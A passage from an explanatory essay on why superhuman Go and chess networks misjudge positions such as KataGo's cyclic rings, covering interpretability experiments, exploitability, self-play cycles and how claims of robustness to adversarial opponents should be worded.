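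But the two channels may not be a ring detector. They may simply encode the mistaken judgment that the group is safe or that one side is winning. Three details fit this explanation better. The difference covers the whole board instead of following the ring, its sign depends on whose turn it is, and it is fainter when the ring really is safe and there is less error to encode. Wang and colleagues also warn that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. When they compared versions of KataGo, the one with the most ring training began to diverge gradually after about layer 11. The divergence became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22, all before layer 26.

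A more cautious version of the claim by Tseng and colleagues is still plausible. A network may respond to rings without having a general concept of a ring that it can use to judge new ones. The repairs worked on some rings and failed on others, which suggests that the network lacks such a concept.

A stronger test would be to copy the two channels from one board into the network's computation on the other. If the network then evaluated the ring correctly, the channels would at least be passing the error on, though the error could still start earlier in the computation. If little changed, the channels would be a side effect. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels but do not report trying it.

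### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Du ran this kind of experiment with ladders on Leela Zero's network. A ladder breaker is a stone in the ladder's path that lets the chased group escape. Du chose Leela Zero because its network has to judge ladders from the stones alone, while KataGo receives information about them from separate code.

Du made 50 pairs of boards, each board with the start of a ladder. The boards in each pair differed only in whether there was a breaker. On average, the network assigned a probability of about 40% to the move that continues the ladder when there was no breaker, and 3% when there was one. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker but replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the other board. If the probability fell, the substituted numbers must have carried information about the breaker.

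Replacing the most important channel in the first five layers, which changes 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the full effect (measured on a logarithmic scale). The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information in this network can travel only two points per layer in each direction, so a distant breaker can affect the ladder move only after several layers. The judgement formed about as early as this limit allows.

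Some channels seemed to track the ladder move by move, but when Du intervened on them, the network's decision did not change. Without that intervention, the channels would have seemed good evidence that the network looks ahead. Du concludes that the network probably uses simple rules of thumb for ladders instead.

When Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the important channel stayed nearly the same, so it doesn't detect ladders as such. The channel also matters for only one of the four directions in which ladders can run. Leela Zero seems to have learned a separate mechanism for each direction, whereas a person learns one rule and turns the board in their head. Nobody could have discovered this difference from the network's ordinary play, because it is about equally accurate in all four directions.

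Du also used the network's internals to predict an error. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and some of its other features on the third row from the bottom interfere with that calculation. Du used this to build a position that should raise the probability of passing in one orientation but not when rotated. The four rotations are equivalent under the rules of Go, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability in one of them as in the others. The position was artificial and the effect harmless, but the same approach might reveal more serious errors before an opponent finds them.

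These experiments show that a superhuman program's network can make correct judgements using several narrow rules, but not that it judges rings this way. Du's boards contained simple ladders with a single breaker, while a fight over a ring can involve several groups, eyes and kos. Du suggested looking next at how the network counts liberties, which would have directly tested Wu's theory.

### Correct moves that a chess network discards

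Researchers have gone further with chess. In work that *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews, McGrath et al. found familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. One was the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops. Jenner et al. found that Leela Chess Zero's network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) breaks that network's computation into simpler parts and traces how the network evaluates several tactical ideas in parallel.

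Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the same program can work out the right move and then not choose it. They fed the output of each of the network's 15 layers straight into the part that selects a move. This shows roughly which move the network would choose if it stopped computing at that layer.

Without search, the whole network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In many of the puzzles it failed, a middle layer favoured the right move but a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. From a larger collection they selected 8,648 that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and 45.6% of these ended in checkmate. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Yet in 97.0% of these 8,648 puzzles, its value estimate was higher after the right move than after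 the one it chose.

The middle layers may have found some of these moves by luck, since they play at about the level of a weak club player and tend to choose checks and captures, which most of the solutions were. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the network was still representing the later moves of the solution. Simple decoding programs could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. Cutting one connection that carries this information often made the right move less likely. But in the puzzles where the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the connection removed that move from first place only 29.9% of the time. Looking ahead therefore contributed to some of the answers, but probably not all.

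The researchers then adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, and its success rate across the 10,000 ordinary puzzles rose to 92.4%. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than recover answers already present in the layers. It made the network favor riskier moves, which helps in puzzles. Still, the results support the view that a general preference for safe moves overrode correct tactical ones.

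This is the closest parallel in a program to the chess experts who missed a short mate but found it in the control position. In both cases, a habit that usually works kept the player from using an idea it had available. A game record alone could not have shown that the idea was available, because the player would have made the same bad move without it.

KataGo's trouble with rings looks different because its value estimate is itself wrong, which is why more search helps so little. The chess program recovers the discarded moves with enough search, and its value estimates nearly always favored the correct side even before that. Nobody has reported finding a correct judgement of the ring in an earlier layer of KataGo's network, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to find one either.

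### Othello boards and taxi routes

Much of the wider argument about world models concerns networks that learn how a domain works from sequences alone. In a well-known example, Li et al. trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which a player turns over the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Its input was only the list of earlier moves, not the board, so to predict well it had to either rely on surface patterns in the moves or infer where the discs were.

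*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two tests of this. The researchers first trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the board state from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So they also changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, while leaving the list of moves alone. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it, so the network was using something that worked like a board.

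Simple probes at first failed to find the black and white discs. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Nanda et al. succeeded by training 64 probes, one per square, to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. The information had been there in a different form, so a failed search for rings inside a Go network would be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent them.

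Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks' next turns were almost always legal. The researchers tested whether the networks had learned a coherent map by comparing different routes to the same junction. Someone with a map would accept the same onward directions whichever route they had taken, and would distinguish between junctions that allow different directions.

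The networks often failed both tests. The map reconstructed from their directions contained streets that don't exist and could not physically fit. Closing 1% of the streets and forcing detours cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random journeys did better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random journeys cover more of the city. Self-play may have a similar drawback, since two strong players rarely let a large ring form.

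In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's law of gravitation. It did badly, and the formulas that best described its answers were wrong and differed between samples of solar systems.

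Predicting the next position well doesn't show that a network has learned a correct general model. There is still a fair defence of the network, since it did what it was trained to do and the task didn't require Newton's law. A small amount of further training also tests what the network can easily learn, as well as what it already represents.

These studies can't settle the case of KataGo, because the Othello and taxi networks had to discover the board or the map, while KataGo's code supplies the board. They do offer a standard of proof. Accurate play in familiar cases isn't enough to show a coherent model, and neither is a successful probe unless changing the network's internal numbers changes its behaviour. No published experiment on rings has met that standard.

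### Missing understanding or a patchwork

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of Wang's team, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that the human victories over KataGo showed "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". In his view, systems like KataGo understand only the kinds of situation they have met and can't generalise in ways that people find easy.

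The best objection to Russell's view is that KataGo constantly generalises. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and KataGo evaluates most of these better than any person. After its first practice with rings, it handled many that it had not trained on. Someone who shares Russell's view could reply that most new positions are new arrangements of familiar shapes, and that a large ring is a rare exception. The disagreement is then about how unfamiliar a case must be before getting it right counts as understanding.

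Wu attributes the same failures to partly correct rules. Writing as lightvector, he says that these networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another for determining life and/or group strength". Go Magic's version of his interview makes the milder claim that "certain heuristics work for ordinary groups, then fail on cyclic shapes". On this reading, KataGo judges positions with a patchwork of such rules that covers nearly everything in normal games. Du's four ladder mechanisms are a small example.

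This reading fits any player who gets some positions right and others wrong, because any such player can be said to follow rules that work only sometimes. It explains something only if it specifies a rule and predicts where the rule will fail. Wu's theory of double counting does this, and part of it has held up, since breaking the ring usually removes the error. But this would also happen if rings caused errors for a different reason. A better test would vary the number of real eyes and liberties on a ring and check whether the network's errors match a repeated count. For example, if the network counts each eye twice, it should still count zero eyes on a ring that has none.

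The two readings are compatible if they apply to different things. KataGo has a brittle representation of whether groups will live, and it seems to lack a general rule for rings, such as counting each eye and liberty once. If it had that rule and merely failed to apply it, a modest amount of training should have corrected its errors on most rings together. Instead, new adversaries kept finding rings that it still misjudged after training. These results fit a missing rule better than an unused one, but the evidence is indirect, because training can also add a special case without bringing an existing general rule into use.

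### The same inference applied to people

Repeating one class of error does not prove that a player has no model of the game, since human experts do it too. Chess specialists misjudged a familiar plan because of one bishop, and Go professionals appear to have undervalued good opening moves for decades. Wu says that two-headed dragons also trick people at first, and that some capturing races remain difficult for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Another participant in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* writes that "Human understanding has gaps and AI understanding has - possibly other - gaps".

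People's everyday judgement in Go may not differ much in kind from that of programs. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes his own play as mostly quick recognition of shapes, with some reading ahead. KataGo divides the work similarly between its network and its search. If relying on patterns that sometimes fail ruled out understanding, most good human play would not show understanding either.

When a pattern is misleading, a person can check it in a way that KataGo cannot. A person who doubts whether a ring is safe can put a finger on one stone, go round the group and count each liberty once. This takes no talent and works on a ring of any shape. KataGo can only search, and its search evaluates positions with the same network that misjudged the ring. Its program code can detect exactly when a group has run out of liberties, but the network receives exact counts only up to three. The search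 also does not generalize from what it finds. Wu notes that when a program without special help solves a ladder in one variation, it has to solve it again in the next, while a person reads it once and remembers the result.

People don't always use this advantage, as the chess experts who missed the short mate showed. But a warning is often enough to make them use it. Someone told that rings are dangerous can apply the count to the next one, whereas KataGo has no input for such advice.

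That difference may have as much to do with language as with Go. A fairer test would be to show rings to players who have never seen one, tell them only who won each game, and count how many examples they need to judge new rings correctly.

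## What a claim of robustness can rest on

Nobody can yet identify a Go program's weaknesses by inspecting its network, so a claim that the program is robust has to rest on theory about its training or on its game results. Good average results are the most common evidence, but they are easy to misread.

### Exploitability and average results

Take a game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses, and count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Let v(π, σ) be the average score of a player who follows strategy π against an opponent who follows strategy σ. The value of the game, v*, is the highest average score that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. Timbers et al. measure how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

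exploitability of π = v* − min v(π, σ)

The minimum is over all of the opponent's strategies, and the strategy that produces it is called the best response to π.

In rock-paper-scissors the value of the game is 0, and a player can guarantee that average by choosing each move at random with probability one third. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the rock player's exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. Suppose nine in ten opponents play scissors and the tenth plays paper. The rock player averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against them, while the random player averages 0. Ranking the two by results would put the completely exploitable player far ahead of the unexploitable one, and more games against the same opponents would only make that ranking look more certain.

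Trained programs can show the same gap. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, Timbers et al. matched a program trained by a standard method against a nearly unexploitable one. The latter won 0.72 units per game, only about 30% of what the best response would have won. The losing program was slightly more exploitable than a player that picks its moves at random. A nearly unexploitable opponent can leave most of a weakness unexploited because its strategy is designed to be safe, not to find errors.

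The value of Go is also 0 if each side plays each colour equally often. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary and lost 97.3%, for an average score of −0.946. Its exploitability at the setting tested is therefore at least 0.946 out of 1.

Nearly every Go player would have an exploitability close to 1 too. If a player always answers the same position with the same move, an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it every game. Timbers et al. point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. A perfect player would presumably also beat any professional almost every time. Exploitability alone therefore can't distinguish KataGo's weakness from ordinary human imperfection, and Timbers et al. suggest also asking how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

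A claim of robustness depends on who searched for weaknesses. Timbers et al. attacked versions of a chess program that they had trained themselves. They beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but none from 100,000 steps or later. The later versions were not strong, since the network without search could not beat the weakest level of Stockfish. They suspect the later attacks failed because their attacker never won a first game to learn from.

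### What self-play guarantees

Wang and colleagues cite a proof that idealised self-play converges on unexploitable play. In the classic procedure, called fictitious play, a player finds the best response each round to the average of its opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock moves on to paper, then scissors, then rock again, in longer and longer runs. Any single choice is easy to beat, but over the whole history the share of each move approaches a third, and that mixture is unexploitable.

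The simplest practical version of self-play trains each new player against only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each player beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces this failure to the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The paper proves that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game are the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the result is the difference between the two ratings, while in the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part but can keep repeating the same strategies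 on the cyclic part.

A cycle can also go unnoticed until all its players are known. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, human players, early KataGo and later KataGo seemed to form a simple ranking before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary.

KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in several ways. It finds only the improvements that its own search turns up, not a best response, and that search tends to miss the danger to a ring. Old games also drop out, because the network learns from a sliding window of recent positions. By the formula that Tseng and colleagues give, the window holds only about 34 million positions under the default settings once training has produced a billion. Finally, people download the latest network, whereas the guarantee for fictitious play covers the average strategy over the whole history.

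Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a reason to think that cycles, in which strategies beat one another in a circle, should matter little for strong programs. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level form such cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near perfect play.

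"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player has an identity number and spells it out with its early stones on its own half of the board. Half a board has room for at least 1,000 bits, which is enough to identify 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. Once both players know whom they are facing, they look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. No serious player would behave like this, so the proof has no bearing on strong play.

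The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 simple search programs per game and found the expected shape in real games, including Go on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with cycles most common at middle ratings.

Wang and colleagues treat their adversary as evidence against this picture, but the top is supposed to narrow towards perfect play, and KataGo may still be far from perfect although it beats every human. The samples also could not have revealed a weakness like KataGo's, because none of the players in them had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that cycles may cause more problems for learning algorithms than for people, since an algorithm that has to beat a given opponent may find a weak strategy that beats only that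 opponent.

One proposed remedy is to train against a varied population. If the population contains a complete set of rival styles at one level, any player that beats all of them provably belongs to a higher level. For Go, however, nobody knows how to tell when a population is complete, and nine successive ring adversaries were evidently not enough.

### How ordinary results hide a weakness

Suppose a program loses 0.1% of its ordinary games and 97% of the games in which its opponent uses a known attack. If a share q of its opponents are attackers, its overall loss rate is:

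(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.97

| Share of opponents who attack | Overall loss rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.07% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.79% |
| all | 97% |

If one game in 10,000 is against an attacker who almost always wins, the program loses about 11 games in 10,000 instead of 10. Chance alone typically shifts that number by about three. Even someone who knew the ordinary loss rate exactly would need more than 400,000 games before the extra losses stood out by two standard errors.

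The problem would show up much sooner if developers published losses by opponent rather than only a total. If every ordinary opponent has a 0.1% chance of winning a game, the chance that a given opponent wins two games out of two is one in a million.

The share of attackers among opponents can also change quickly. If a method known to one person appeared in a popular video, the program's loss rate would rise even though the program had not changed. An average from last year's games predicts next year's results only if the mix of opponents stays the same.

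Even a perfect score is evidence of robustness only against the opponent tested. The patched KataGo won 1,000 straight games against the passing adversary. This gave 95% confidence that its loss rate against that opponent was below about 0.3%, but did not indicate how it would do against the cyclic attack.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness that are more useful than exploitability for a game as large as Go.

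The definition of human-robustness uses a thought experiment in which an all-knowing observer watches the system play and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust in a given environment if there are no moments at which such a person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

The observer chooses the moments because an ordinary person can't know in advance where a superhuman program will fail. "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law and means normal knowledge of a field without genius, although the bar could be set at professional level. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as the needless captures some beginners make that happen to spoil an attack. In Go, a substantially better result means winning a game that the program would have lost.

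The environment is the set of opponents the system may face. In the Go experiments, these are opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and the ability to query the program's network. Without this limit, no program could meet the definition. For example, an overwhelmingly strong opponent might resign whenever it detected that a human had taken over.

A program's training-compute robustness at level p is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against the program, while using no more computing per move than the program does. Researchers can only establish upper limits, because an attack that needs less computing may always exist. One limit at the 50% level is the computing used to train the program itself, since an equally strong opponent would win half the games. An attacker who has the program's weights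 can copy them, which reduces the training needed to zero, so Tseng and colleagues concentrate on attackers who can query the network but not copy it.

The figure also depends on which computing is counted. Training the adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 9% as much computing as training KataGo, including the training of the older adversary from which it started, but only 0.7% without it. Estimates of the computing used to train KataGo also vary. Wang and colleagues put the original cyclic adversary's training at 14% of KataGo's, while Tseng and colleagues put the same adversary's at 10%.

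Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computing per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A program that gains much more slowly against the adversary isn't correcting its mistake efficiently.

The benefit of extra search differed most between two ring attacks. Against the bamboo-joint adversary, eight times as much search improved the victim's results by about 800 rating points under the usual formula. Against the large-ring adversary, 16 times as much search improved the May 2024 network's results by only about 150 points. A program can therefore fail the human-robustness test against an attack, as both victims did, and still overcome that attack with a little more search.

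### Would a human expert pass?

Tseng and colleagues summarise human-robustness as worst-case performance that is better than average human performance. This is a demanding standard that people seldom have to meet. To apply it to a Go professional, an observer would pick moments in the game for an ordinary amateur to take over.

Probably no professional would meet the definition if it were read literally. A single moment at which an amateur would reliably have avoided disaster is enough to disqualify a player, and tiredness and time pressure are likely to produce a few of these over a long career. The amateur also has an advantage, because being asked to take over may itself warn them that something important is happening, a warning the professional didn't have.

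A more informative question is whether a professional repeatedly fails in one class of positions that amateurs handle well. Nobody has found an example among top professionals, though stronger amateurs misplay a few chess endings more often than weaker ones do.

Unlike KataGo, professionals have never faced opponents trained on their replies. Against opponents who are just trying to play good moves, KataGo also comes close to meeting the definition of robustness, because dangerous rings of stones almost never form. The definition can therefore support a claim that people are more robust than KataGo only if both face the same kind of opponent.

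### How recent claims are worded

A program can beat the best human players without being robust, though a headline can easily give the opposite impression. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) are careful about this distinction in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the squares near their own, and try to capture each other's base. The program trained for seven days on four graphics chips, playing only against its current version.

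In two months on the game's public ranking ladder, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and another top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues say this kind of record is what they mean by calling the program superhuman.

The records support that claim, although more firmly against Mithraaaa than against shimatetsu, where the lower confidence bound on the win rate is only 51%. They do not show how the program would do against an opponent trained to beat it, and the study reports no such test. Such a test would be useful because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, cycles often arise in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, and Generals.io has both. The developers of an earlier program for the same game also found that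 self-play without extra guidance produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

Some evidence does support claims of robustness. Straka and colleagues cite work by Rudolph and colleagues in which well-tuned simple methods did at least as well on standard test games as methods that train against populations. Mithraaaa also played 256 games against the Generals.io program, which stayed the same throughout. A player that good had a fair chance to find a simple trick, but still lost 74% of the games. This is evidence against weaknesses that a person can find just by playing, but Mithraaaa could not play a million practice games or look up the program's likely replies. All the replays are public, so anyone could check whether the program's losses follow a pattern.

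The study uses the word "robust" for one design choice. The final program averages the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which Straka and colleagues expect to help against a wider range of opponents. They played the averaged network against the latest one, and near the end of training the averaged network was still 32 rating points stronger. This comparison used only one opponent, so it did not test whether averaging helps against others.

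Even a claim to be the best program can depend on how the games are counted. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden cards and a lot of luck. Fifty of them played one another, 500 games per pair. The table shows the leader under each way of counting.

| Program | Games won | Rank by rating | Opponents beaten | Rank by opponents beaten |
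|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader by rating | 58.5% | 1 | 38 of 49 | 8 |
| Leader by opponents beaten | 57.0% | 2 | 47 of 49 | 1 |

The top-rated program won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent but only 37% against its hardest. The other program won between 49% and 70% of its games, depending on the opponent. Big wins over weak opponents raise a program's rating, so the rating partly hides a bad result against a particular rival.

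Among the top 20 programs, 15% of all possible trios formed a circle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. There would be no circles if the higher-ranked program always won, and 25% of trios would form one if every result were a coin flip. Some of the circles are probably due to chance, because many of the programs were about equally strong. But the lower-rated program won by a statistically significant margin in 26 of the 190 pairs, and chance would produce only about five such results even if all the programs were equal.

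The choice of opponents also mattered. Ananda Kumar trained one group of programs against a fixed set of outside opponents for much of their training. These programs did best against a random player, a simple rule-based player and two language models, but finished on average 17.7th of 20 against the other trained programs. The group came from a single training recipe that was not repeated with different random starting points, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a developer could truthfully call these programs the hardest to beat or among the easiest, depending on the opponents. None of the 50 programs faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it, so even the most consistent program's low of 49% does not measure its worst case.

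### Stating the claim

A claim of robustness should name the opponents, give the worst result alongside the average, and describe what the attacker could see and do. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) shows how much these conditions can matter in an experiment on Leduc poker. The attacker removes some of the victim's legal moves, which changes the game itself, unlike the attacks on KataGo. The victim lost 2.30 units per hand when the attacker could see its private card, 1.71 when the attacker saw only public information, and 0.98 when moves disappeared at random.

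How much computing power the attacker used matters for the same reason, and so does whether the attack was developed before or after the defence. Wu announced KataGo's first repair under the title "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now" (cited by Tseng and colleagues). The resistance was indeed partial, since the repair stopped the old attack but not a retrained one.

A claim of robustness also needs a human baseline, because some defeats reveal little about judgement. In an early version of their study, Timbers et al. report that their Go attacker, like the passing adversary, won because of how computer rules score dead stones. The ring attacks are more serious because amateurs can defend against them.

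For KataGo's May 2024 network, a claim with all of these parts might read as follows: At 65,536 visits per move, the network lost 56% of its games to an adversary trained after the latest repair. The adversary's developers could query the network freely, and they used 9% as much computing as KataGo's training had taken. An amateur could probably have avoided the losing mistakes. Nobody could make the same kind of claim about a Go professional, because there would be nothing to report for the attacker's access, computing or win rate.
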